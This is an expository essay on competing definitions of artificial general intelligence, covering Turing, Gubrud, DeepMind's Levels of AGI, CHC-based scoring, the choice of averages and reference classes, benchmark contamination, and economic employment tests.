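# What Should Count as Artificial General Intelligence: Capability, Autonomy and Organisation as Criteria

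## What a definition of general intelligence has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task instead of one or a few. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a generally intelligent machine could also draft a contract, find the fault in a pump and learn a new card game. Most people in the field would accept this definition, but they disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be, how good the machine must be at each one, whether it must learn and act by itself, and whether AGI has to be a single machine. When leading figures at OpenAI and Nvidia declared in September 2026 that AGI had been achieved, the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

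### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which the physicist Mark Gubrud worried that new technologies would set off an arms race between equals. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

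Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase, and others later invented it again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The editors disliked the existing term "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a label for a program like the chess champion Deep Blue. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel says that he didn't find the new name very exciting and learned of Gubrud's paper only later. The two editors' definition, quoted in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?*,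 requires more than Gubrud's did, including some self-understanding, "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation.

The name also implied a criticism of existing AI research. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, speaking in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of work on single games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone else's research. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks there is no general intelligence in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. The range of tasks expected of such a system has also narrowed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted machines that would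 read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and most definitions now cover only cognitive tasks, roughly what a person can do at a computer.

Gubrud's indifference to consciousness had a precedent in Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game, because answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would require polling people on how they use them, which Turing thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. To the objection that a machine might write a sonnet and feel nothing, Turing replied that we cannot inspect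 other people's feelings either, and that an oral examiner judges understanding from the answers. He conceded that a machine might do something worth calling thinking, in a way very unlike ours, and still lose, but he thought this was no concern if a machine played well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test in 2025, which barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

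### Generality and level of ability

A good player of Turing's game needs both breadth, since the interrogator may ask about anything, and a human level of skill. A system can easily have one without the other. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells him that AGI therefore arrived with language models. That conclusion depends on defining AGI by breadth alone, whereas many people now use the term for something close to superhuman ability. Goertzel also treats generality and degree of intelligence as separate quantities, and he adds that no real system will ever be totally general.

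A definition of general intelligence has to specify how to combine scores from different tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines two measures over a collection of tasks, each with a probability of coming up. One is the average score. The other is the highest score that the system reaches or beats on all but a small fraction δ of the tasks. Suppose a specialist scores 1 on 60 per cent of the tasks and 0 on the rest, while an all-rounder scores 0.6 on every task. Both average 0.6, but with δ at 10 per cent, the specialist scores 0 on the second measure and the all-rounder still scores 0.6. A high average is weak evidence of generality because high scores on some tasks can make up for failure on others.

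### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

AI tests usually evaluate a model and a harness together. A *model* is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. A *harness* is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and instructions and controls what input it receives at each step. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

From here on, *agent* means an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions and using tools. The term has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the wordings of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for the user, and Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording focuses on completing the task, while Anthropic's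 focuses on what controls the steps. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree, which they assess on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

These distinctions can change a result greatly. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, using two harnesses. The AGI Society reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests.

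### The four choices

A definition of AGI has to specify four things. The *property tested* is what the system must have, such as skill at tasks, speed of learning or independence. The *unit of assessment* is what is being judged, which could be a model, a model with its harness, a group of agents or an institution. The *reference class is* the people or groups the system is compared with. The *threshold* is how well the system must do compared with them, and on how much of the test.

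The table sets out five definitions in these terms. The third comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which grades systems on ten areas of cognition from human psychology and gives each system a percentage score. The fourth, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), is a rough characterisation rather than a sharp definition, and the report uses the term informally. The last is the working definition in *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

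| Definition | Property tested | Unit of assessment | Reference class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Typed conversation | A digital computer with its program | A man playing the same part | Interrogators err as often as with the man |
| Gubrud | General knowledge and reasoning, put to industrial and military use | "AI systems" | The human brain | Usable in nearly any phase of operations |
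| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten areas of cognition | An AI system | A well-educated adult | Equal versatility and proficiency |
| Genewein and colleagues | Cognitive tasks | "A system" | The median person | Median level on most tasks |
| METR | Non-physical work, including projects lasting months | "AI" | Experts | The vast majority of such work |

The unit column, which covers what counts as one system, has the least detail. Turing allowed only digital computers, having noticed that a looser rule might admit a person whom engineers had grown from a single cell. In the later definitions, "system" could mean a bare model, a model with a search engine, or a thousand copies working together. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the human level, and they say explicitly that one such system may consist of millions of instances.

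A definition also has to specify the humans it compares a system with. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side may have. The human standard also rises as technology improves, because better tools make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues take this to an absurd conclusion, in which humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. They avoid this by specifying that a superintelligence should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

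Majumdar draws the strictest conclusion. He writes the claim that an agent A is an AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ the probability of each task, Π the measure of performance and B a budget of computing, memory, samples, time and calls to tools. On his account, the claim is undefined if any of these is missing. A claim about AGI has to state them because listeners don't usually fill them in the same way. "Tall" also needs a comparison class, but people can use the word without naming one because listeners usually supply the same class.

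### One chatbot, several verdicts

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions from the public, ten on each of ten subjects, including tax and car repair. It can call a search engine, and it sometimes asks a human expert. The model alone gets 62 questions right. The chatbot gets 81 with the search engine and 93 with both the search engine and the expert. A typical adult gets 45 with no aids and 70 with a search engine. A panel of specialists, each answering on their own subject, gets 90.

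If the property is correct answers and the threshold is a total at least equal to the reference class's, the result depends on the reference class and on what counts as part of the unit being tested, even though the model is never retrained. The model alone passes against the unaided adult but fails against the adult with a search engine. With a search engine of its own, it passes that comparison but fails against the specialists. If the unit includes the human expert, it beats even the specialists, but it is no longer entirely artificial.

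The threshold could instead require the chatbot to match the adult in every subject, with both still using search engines. If the chatbot gets three car-repair questions right and the adult gets six, the chatbot fails, even though it leads by 11 points overall.

The choice of property matters just as much. Someone who cares about learning will want to know how the chatbot handles unfamiliar kinds of problems, and 81 correct answers on familiar material are little evidence of that. Someone who cares about autonomy, meaning here how far a system can finish work without human help, will count each message to the expert against it. A manager might count the same messages in its favour, because it is useful for a junior employee to know when to ask for help.

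A definition can defensibly allow or ban outside help, as long as the same rule applies to the AI system and the human it is compared with. A ban might seem simpler, but a person without notes, colleagues or the internet is an odd model of how people think and work.

Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a psychological profile or on efficiency in learning new skills did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may be out of date. The verdicts differ because of the definitions used, so newer models would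 not necessarily bring them into agreement.

### Capability and organisation

A *capability criterion* is a test of general intelligence based on what a system can do or learn to do, however it is built. Turing's game and the other definitions in the table are capability criteria. An *organisational criterion* is a test based on how parts such as models, tools, rules and people are arranged and governed. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leans towards an organisational criterion because it replaces the question of which model is smartest with that of which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives can produce general intelligence at scale.

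Capability and organisation are often compatible as criteria, because capability is a property and an organisation is often the unit that has it. One can hold that general intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, and also that a group of agents has this competence through a division of labour, though no single agent has it alone. The question in *Pathways to AGI* presupposes some such combination. Finding out whether an arrangement of models and institutions has produced general intelligence requires a test of general intelligence, and the obvious candidates are tests of what the arrangement can do.

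The capability and organisational criteria conflict when someone treats organisation itself as what makes a system generally intelligent. Suppose two groups of agents produce identical work on every task, but only one has rules for catching errors and for deciding who may change its goals. The groups are equally intelligent by a capability criterion, but only the one with rules might qualify by a strict organisational criterion. A defender of capability can answer that good error-checking will eventually show in the results, which would make organisation a cause of general intelligence rather than part of its definition. That answer is convincing for error-checking but weaker for rules about who sets the goals, since those can change what a group works towards without changing how well it works.

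## Performance across many cognitive tasks

Under the most common capability criterion, a system is generally intelligent if it does well enough on a wide enough range of cognitive tasks. This criterion has three main versions. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a grid for classifying systems by the breadth and depth of their abilities. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors adapted human intelligence tests to give AI systems a percentage score. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that current systems already qualify by the standard we apply to people.

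### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a scheme that classifies systems by generality and performance. *Generality*, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. *Performance*, or depth, is how well it does a task compared with people. Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator. The table shows the other five levels, with some of the examples given in 2023.

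| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
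| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein shapes) | None |

Morris and colleagues rated a general system by the level it reached on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated it Emerging overall. They thought Competent AGI was the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI.

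As with Turing's and Gubrud's definitions, the system need not be conscious or think like a person. Physical tasks don't count, but *metacognitive* ones do, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The system also doesn't have to be in use, since laws or social objections might prevent people from using a capable system. Autonomy has a separate scale, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool.

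Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. Their levels refer to "most" tasks, but elsewhere they expect the pass mark to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, since people can't do every task either. A system that reaches the Competent standard on 70 per cent of tasks therefore may or may not be a Competent AGI. They also write that to show that a system is not an AGI, one simply has to find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. This is hard to reconcile with a pass mark below 100 per cent. If some failures are allowed, one mistake by a chatbot doesn't rule it out as an AGI, and a critic has to show that such failures are common.

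### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks and his co-authors took their list of tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. When psychologists give many different tests to many people, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and scores on some tests are especially strongly correlated. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that would account for this pattern. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines the results of more than a century of such studies, and almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, at least implicitly.

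The theory has three layers, with a general factor called *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. A version described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has 16 broad abilities. *A Definition of AGI* drops six of these, including smell, touch and bodily movement, because its score is meant to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. The rest became ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that gets all 100 points counts as an AGI. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models.

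| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
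| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

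GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for memory storage, avoiding made-up facts, or visual reasoning such as mentally rotating a shape. In August 2026 the official page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's overall score of 57 per cent is weak evidence about its successors.

Weighting the ten domains equally has odd effects. Planning a sequence of actions is worth one point, the same as judging simple patterns in music, while transcribing speech is worth four. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight, so a system with no body could never score more than 50 per cent, however well it reasoned. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that other weightings could be reasonable. As Aguilera Briones points out, the theory came from people who were not trying to judge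 AI, but this independence doesn't extend to the choices of how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and add up the scores.

### Uneven profiles

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged", and the overall score for such a profile depends heavily on the method used to combine the domain scores. Suppose a system scores 9 out of 10 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 81 per cent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

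The right figure depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If each task draws on a single ability, and all ten come up equally often, the system does nine-tenths of its tasks well and fails the rest, so 81 per cent is a fair summary. But if every task needs all ten abilities, the system fails at everything, and the right score is 0. A long project can be like this, since someone who can't remember last week's decisions may be unable to use their skill at planning or arithmetic. Most real work is probably somewhere in between, so the choice of average is partly a factual question about how tasks depend on abilities.

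Existing models can partly compensate for missing abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how developers work around a model's poor long-term memory by putting everything it might need, such as all of a program's code, into the text it reads before answering. This is expensive, and it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can make up for an unreliable memory for facts, but it can't supply what the model learned from working with a particular person. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create an illusion of generality. That seems too harsh as a general rule, since people with bad memories also use workarounds, such as keeping diaries. For a capability criterion, a workaround is as good as the missing ability as long as it works across the whole range of tasks, including those that take more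 than a few days.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the two averages. Both belong to a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain lowers the total, and as *p* approaches −∞ only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent. In support, he notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

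A more serious difficulty is that a single score of zero reduces every mean in which *p* is 0 or less to zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. A minimum of 1 per cent would have given the same model about 39 per cent. In the example of nine 9s and a 0, raising the last score from 0 to 1 would increase the geometric mean from 0 to 72 per cent, while raising it from 1 to 2 would add only another five percentage points.

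The geometric mean also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. The list of 16 broad abilities has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, whereas *A Definition of AGI* treats them as two domains, as newer versions of the theory do. Replacing GPT-5's 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval with a single score of 2 would leave nine domains, raising its arithmetic mean from 57 to 61 per cent and its geometric mean from 0 to 54 per cent. Neither average is therefore a reliable measure of how close an uneven system is to general intelligence.

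One alternative to averaging is to set a minimum for every ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of abilities by its worst result among several tests, and the system reaches a level only if it clears the threshold in every family. Extra skill in mathematics then can't make up for a failure of memory. This suits the idea of generality better than an average does, because a system that fails across a whole area is narrow. But someone still has to choose the areas and show that the tasks people care about depend on each of them.

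Another option is to report the whole profile without a total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and proposes to show where a system falls in the range of human scores on each. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will fail at some things most people can do, though they say researchers have yet to establish how the faculties relate to real-world performance. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend publishing the profile, and they warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. A profile is more informative than a total, but deciding whether a system is an AGI still requires a rule for interpreting the profile.

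### The standard we apply to people

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, does not use a total score. Its argument, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California, has roughly four premises.

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. Clear cases of general intelligence, above all people, show how much is sufficient.
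2. People are generally intelligent even though nobody is perfect, can do every cognitive task or has superhuman abilities. None of these can therefore be a requirement. A human kind of mind isn't one either, and nor is the ability to move, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.
3. We have no single decisive test for general intelligence in people. We judge it from what they say and do, and more impressive performances are stronger evidence. We should judge machines in the same way.
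4. Large language models perform well enough by this standard. They can hold a conversation, and when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, people judged it to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They have also won gold medals at olympiads and solved PhD-level problems in several fields.

Chen and colleagues conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too. They don't require revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they describe as a higher tier of evidence, because few people ever make one.

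The second premise is the strongest and answers many popular objections. For example, making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, because people also have false memories and biases. But the premise shows only that an intelligent being can have gaps, not that any particular gap is compatible with general intelligence, and the gaps in language models are not the usual human ones. Nearly everyone we would consider a clear case of general intelligence can learn something and use it days later. GPT-5 failed every test of this ability in *A Definition of AGI*.

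A defender of the *Nature* argument could point to people with severe amnesia, some of whom can no longer form lasting memories but still reason and converse well. Few of us would say that they had lost their general intelligence. A critic could reply that they need a lot of help to live and could not hold most jobs. Both points are correct, and the two sides disagree about whether general intelligence is the ability to think well about any subject, as Chen and colleagues' argument implies, or the ability to cope with whatever comes up over months or years, which requires lasting memory. A system could therefore score 57 per cent on one definition and qualify as an AGI on the other, even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

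*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, criticises the question itself. It objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own associations. It also describes intelligence as a collection of related abilities rather than one definite thing, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues' position allows for some vagueness, since many useful concepts have clear cases but no sharp boundary. However, clear cases are less helpful for classifying a language model, which resembles them closely in some ways and hardly at all in others.

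### The choice of human reference class

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a system translating from Finnish would be compared with people who know Finnish. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In most countries, a system with a few words of Finnish would beat the typical member of that sample, so the same percentile can reflect very different levels of skill under the two approaches.

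The comparison with skilled adults sets a standard that no individual could meet. A good tax lawyer is unlikely to match the typical practitioner in even a tenth of other professions, or to speak most of the world's languages. If the cognitive tasks include such specialised work, a system could have a far wider range than any human who ever lived and still not be a Competent AGI. *A Definition of AGI* avoids this problem by testing only what well-educated people commonly know and can do. But a score of 100 per cent represents mastery of everything on the test, which Hendrycks and his co-authors say means more than having a college degree. Their examples are also specific to English, with three points for English usage, so a well-educated adult from Japan would probably lose marks for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

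If AGI required a score above the human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, most people would not meet the standard. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would pass. The true share would be larger, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it could not exceed half.

This gives Chen and colleagues a good argument against the stricter definitions, because a test that most people fail does not measure general intelligence. The stricter definitions can still be useful to an employer or a government that may want to know when machines will match a strong all-rounder, and can reasonably name that milestone. If a system has not reached it, they should report that the system falls short of a strong all-rounder, which is a weaker claim than that it lacks general intelligence.

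### Contaminated and saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is *contaminated* if a model has trained on its questions, or on close copies of them, and *saturated* if the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that researchers have documented contamination in widely used tests.

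Contamination is the more damaging of the two for this criterion. Performance on a sample of tasks is supposed to be evidence of performance on the many tasks that nobody tested, and a model's score isn't evidence of that if the model has already seen the answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions and an independent audit of the results. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones. Their definition also specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so a developer can't train on the whole test in advance. However, people then have to grade the answers by hand, and two graders may give the same model different totals. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves unclear whether a performance counts if it depended on a human's careful prompting.

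Saturation matters less than people often suppose, because the definition only requires a system to reach a threshold. If the threshold for an ability is the level of an educated adult, a system that reliably gets nearly everything right on a fair test at that level has met it, even though the test can't show how far above it the system is. Saturation is a problem when the tests cover only part of the range of abilities. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so a system could get top marks on every popular benchmark and still be poor at these. Morris and colleagues proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This would help with both saturation and gaps in coverage, but it would make scores from different years hard to compare.

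### Whether human tests mean the same in a machine

Some critics accept the scores but deny that they show intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, argues that people and language models should not be treated as black boxes and compared by their outputs. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, and we have no other explanation for that behaviour. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence or understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

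In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that engineers designed language models to produce the signs by which we recognise thought. He considers it circular to evaluate a system by the same signs used to build it. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference.

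The usual reply comes from *functionalism*, the view that a mental state or ability is defined by the role it plays, not by the material or process behind it. On this view, understanding a contract means being in a state that lets one draw the right conclusions from it, notice when clauses conflict, and act accordingly. Anything in such a state understands the contract, whether it has neurons or computer chips.

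A functionalist can reply to Vannacci that if neuroscientists completed their account of the brain, the known mechanism would fully explain human behaviour, and by Vannacci's standard we would no longer have grounds for calling ourselves intelligent. That can't be right, so a complete explanation at one level must leave room for another. We can explain a chess program's move by tracing the electrical currents in the computer, and it will still be true that the move protected the queen. "Token prediction" also describes only the form of a model's output, not how the model works out which token should come next in a proof. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* comment with three others, says in Johnson's article that we have built capable systems without understanding why we succeeded.

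The reply to Salvaggio is that people also train for the tests they take. A law student may spend months on past papers, and we still accept a pass as evidence of knowledge if the student can handle new cases. Circularity is a real problem for a test like Turing's, because sounding human is close to what language models learn from their training text. It is a much smaller problem when the answer can be checked independently. Salvaggio himself allows that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, since code either runs or doesn't. The same goes for a proof or a travel plan. His most persuasive examples, such as whether a model can truly keep a lonely person company, concern experience and presence, which are deliberately left out of most capability definitions.

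Functionalists need not hold that good answers are always enough to show intelligence. A table that stored a reply to every possible question would give good answers, but nothing in it would play the role of reasoning. So evidence about a model's inner workings still matters, and finding that a model mostly looked up memorised solutions would count against calling it intelligent.

A further objection concerns measurement rather than the nature of intelligence, so the functionalist reply does not answer it. A short test can tell us a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary probably reasons well, which is why a vocabulary test belongs in an intelligence test. A machine, however, might have one ability without the other. A pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic, for example, is no evidence of good judgement. Morris and colleagues raise a similar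 concern, saying that researchers must check whether psychological tests are valid for machines before using them.

Some evidence suggests that machine abilities are also correlated. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies which found that models trained with more computing power tend to be better at many things. But this tendency allows extreme exceptions, such as GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage. A narrow test designed for humans can therefore show that a machine has the ability it directly tests, but testers have to check related abilities separately.

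## Performance at paid work

A machine's score on a test made for people is weak evidence of its other abilities, so some researchers prefer to look at the work it can do. By this criterion, a system is generally intelligent if it can do most of the work that people do for pay. Employers have always had to judge whether someone can do a job, and jobs cover roughly the range of abilities that people will pay for.

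### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an *employment test*, which AI would pass if it could fully automate economically important jobs. Jobs served as a varied sample of what people can do, and the examples in his lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner and financial examiner. He wanted one general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than a special machine for each. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets a degree.

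The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Sarma and colleagues point out, this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It could mean most working hours or most of what employers spend on wages. Suppose an economy has six cleaners earning $20,000 each and four lawyers earning $60,000 each. A system that can do only the lawyers' work covers 40 per cent of the jobs but 67 per cent of the wages.

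The value of work also changes as machines get better at it. If the system does each lawyer's work for $1,000 a year, and clients buy no more of it than before, legal work shrinks to about 3 per cent of spending. The system would do hardly any of the economically valuable work because it does legal work so cheaply. The charter's definition therefore needs to value work at prices from a fixed date before the machines arrived.

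### Tasks, projects and jobs

Someone who says that AI can do paid work may be making any of four claims.

- *Task parity*: on a sample of tasks from a job, the system's results are as good as a worker's.
- *Project completion*: the system can take a whole assignment from the client's brief to a finished product that the client would accept.
- *Replaceability*: an employer could hand a worker's job to the system and still get the work done.
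- *Displacement*: employers have done this, and fewer people have the job as a result.

Displacement doesn't imply the other three. An employer may dismiss staff because it wrongly believes a machine can do their work, or customers may accept worse work at a tenth of the price.

A job is also more than a list of tasks, because the worker has to find out what needs doing, notice when something has gone wrong and answer for the result. Experts seem to think about tasks and jobs differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt. A machine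 that was better at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is probably due mostly to the wording of the questions.

### A job that needs a licence

Suppose a firm employs ten structural engineers for 40 hours a week each. An AI system can do 90 per cent of their tasks, such as calculations and drawings, which take up 36 of each engineer's 40 hours. The engineers spend the other four hours approving and signing designs, which the law requires a licensed engineer to do for every design.

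The claim of task parity is true for nine-tenths of the job. If testers sample only tasks that produce a file, they won't test signing, and the system may score 100 per cent.

The system completes no projects by itself, because it can't sign designs and clients can't build from unsigned ones. If the missing 10 per cent had instead consisted of a few unusual projects, the system could have completed nearly all the others.

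How many workers a system can replace depends on how long people take to check its work. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to check work that used to take 36, and four hours for the rest of the job, including signing. Ten such jobs would then leave 120 hours of human work, enough for three engineers. The system could therefore replace seven of the ten engineers, even though it can't do any one engineer's whole job.

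Whether the system displaces anyone depends on the firm, its customers and its insurer. The firm might dismiss seven of its ten engineers, or it might cut its prices, attract more than three times as many orders and keep all ten. Its insurer might also forbid it to use the system.

If the government let the system sign designs, and its judgement were good enough, it would go from completing no projects to completing all of them without any change to the system. An excellent engineer from abroad can't sign the designs either, but that doesn't show a lack of intelligence. A capability test should therefore measure whether the system could do the reserved tasks well if the law allowed it.

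### Evidence on sampled tasks

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, is mainly a test of task parity. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, it covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped to design the tasks, which include a report on buying new rifles for a police department. Expert graders compared a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, reported by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 429*, Claude Opus 4.1 beat or tied with the professional's work in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 38.8 per cent.

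These figures are further from parity than they look, because ties count in the models' favour. If graders call a fifth of the comparisons a tie, two equally good workers would each win or tie 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI also found the models roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts, but this leaves out the time people spend writing the brief and checking the result. Transformer notes that the models did best when they were given all of the brief, data and requirements, and less well in occupations that depend on relationships or on guessing what a client wants. In GDPval a person has already decided what the task is, and that decision can be a large part of a job.

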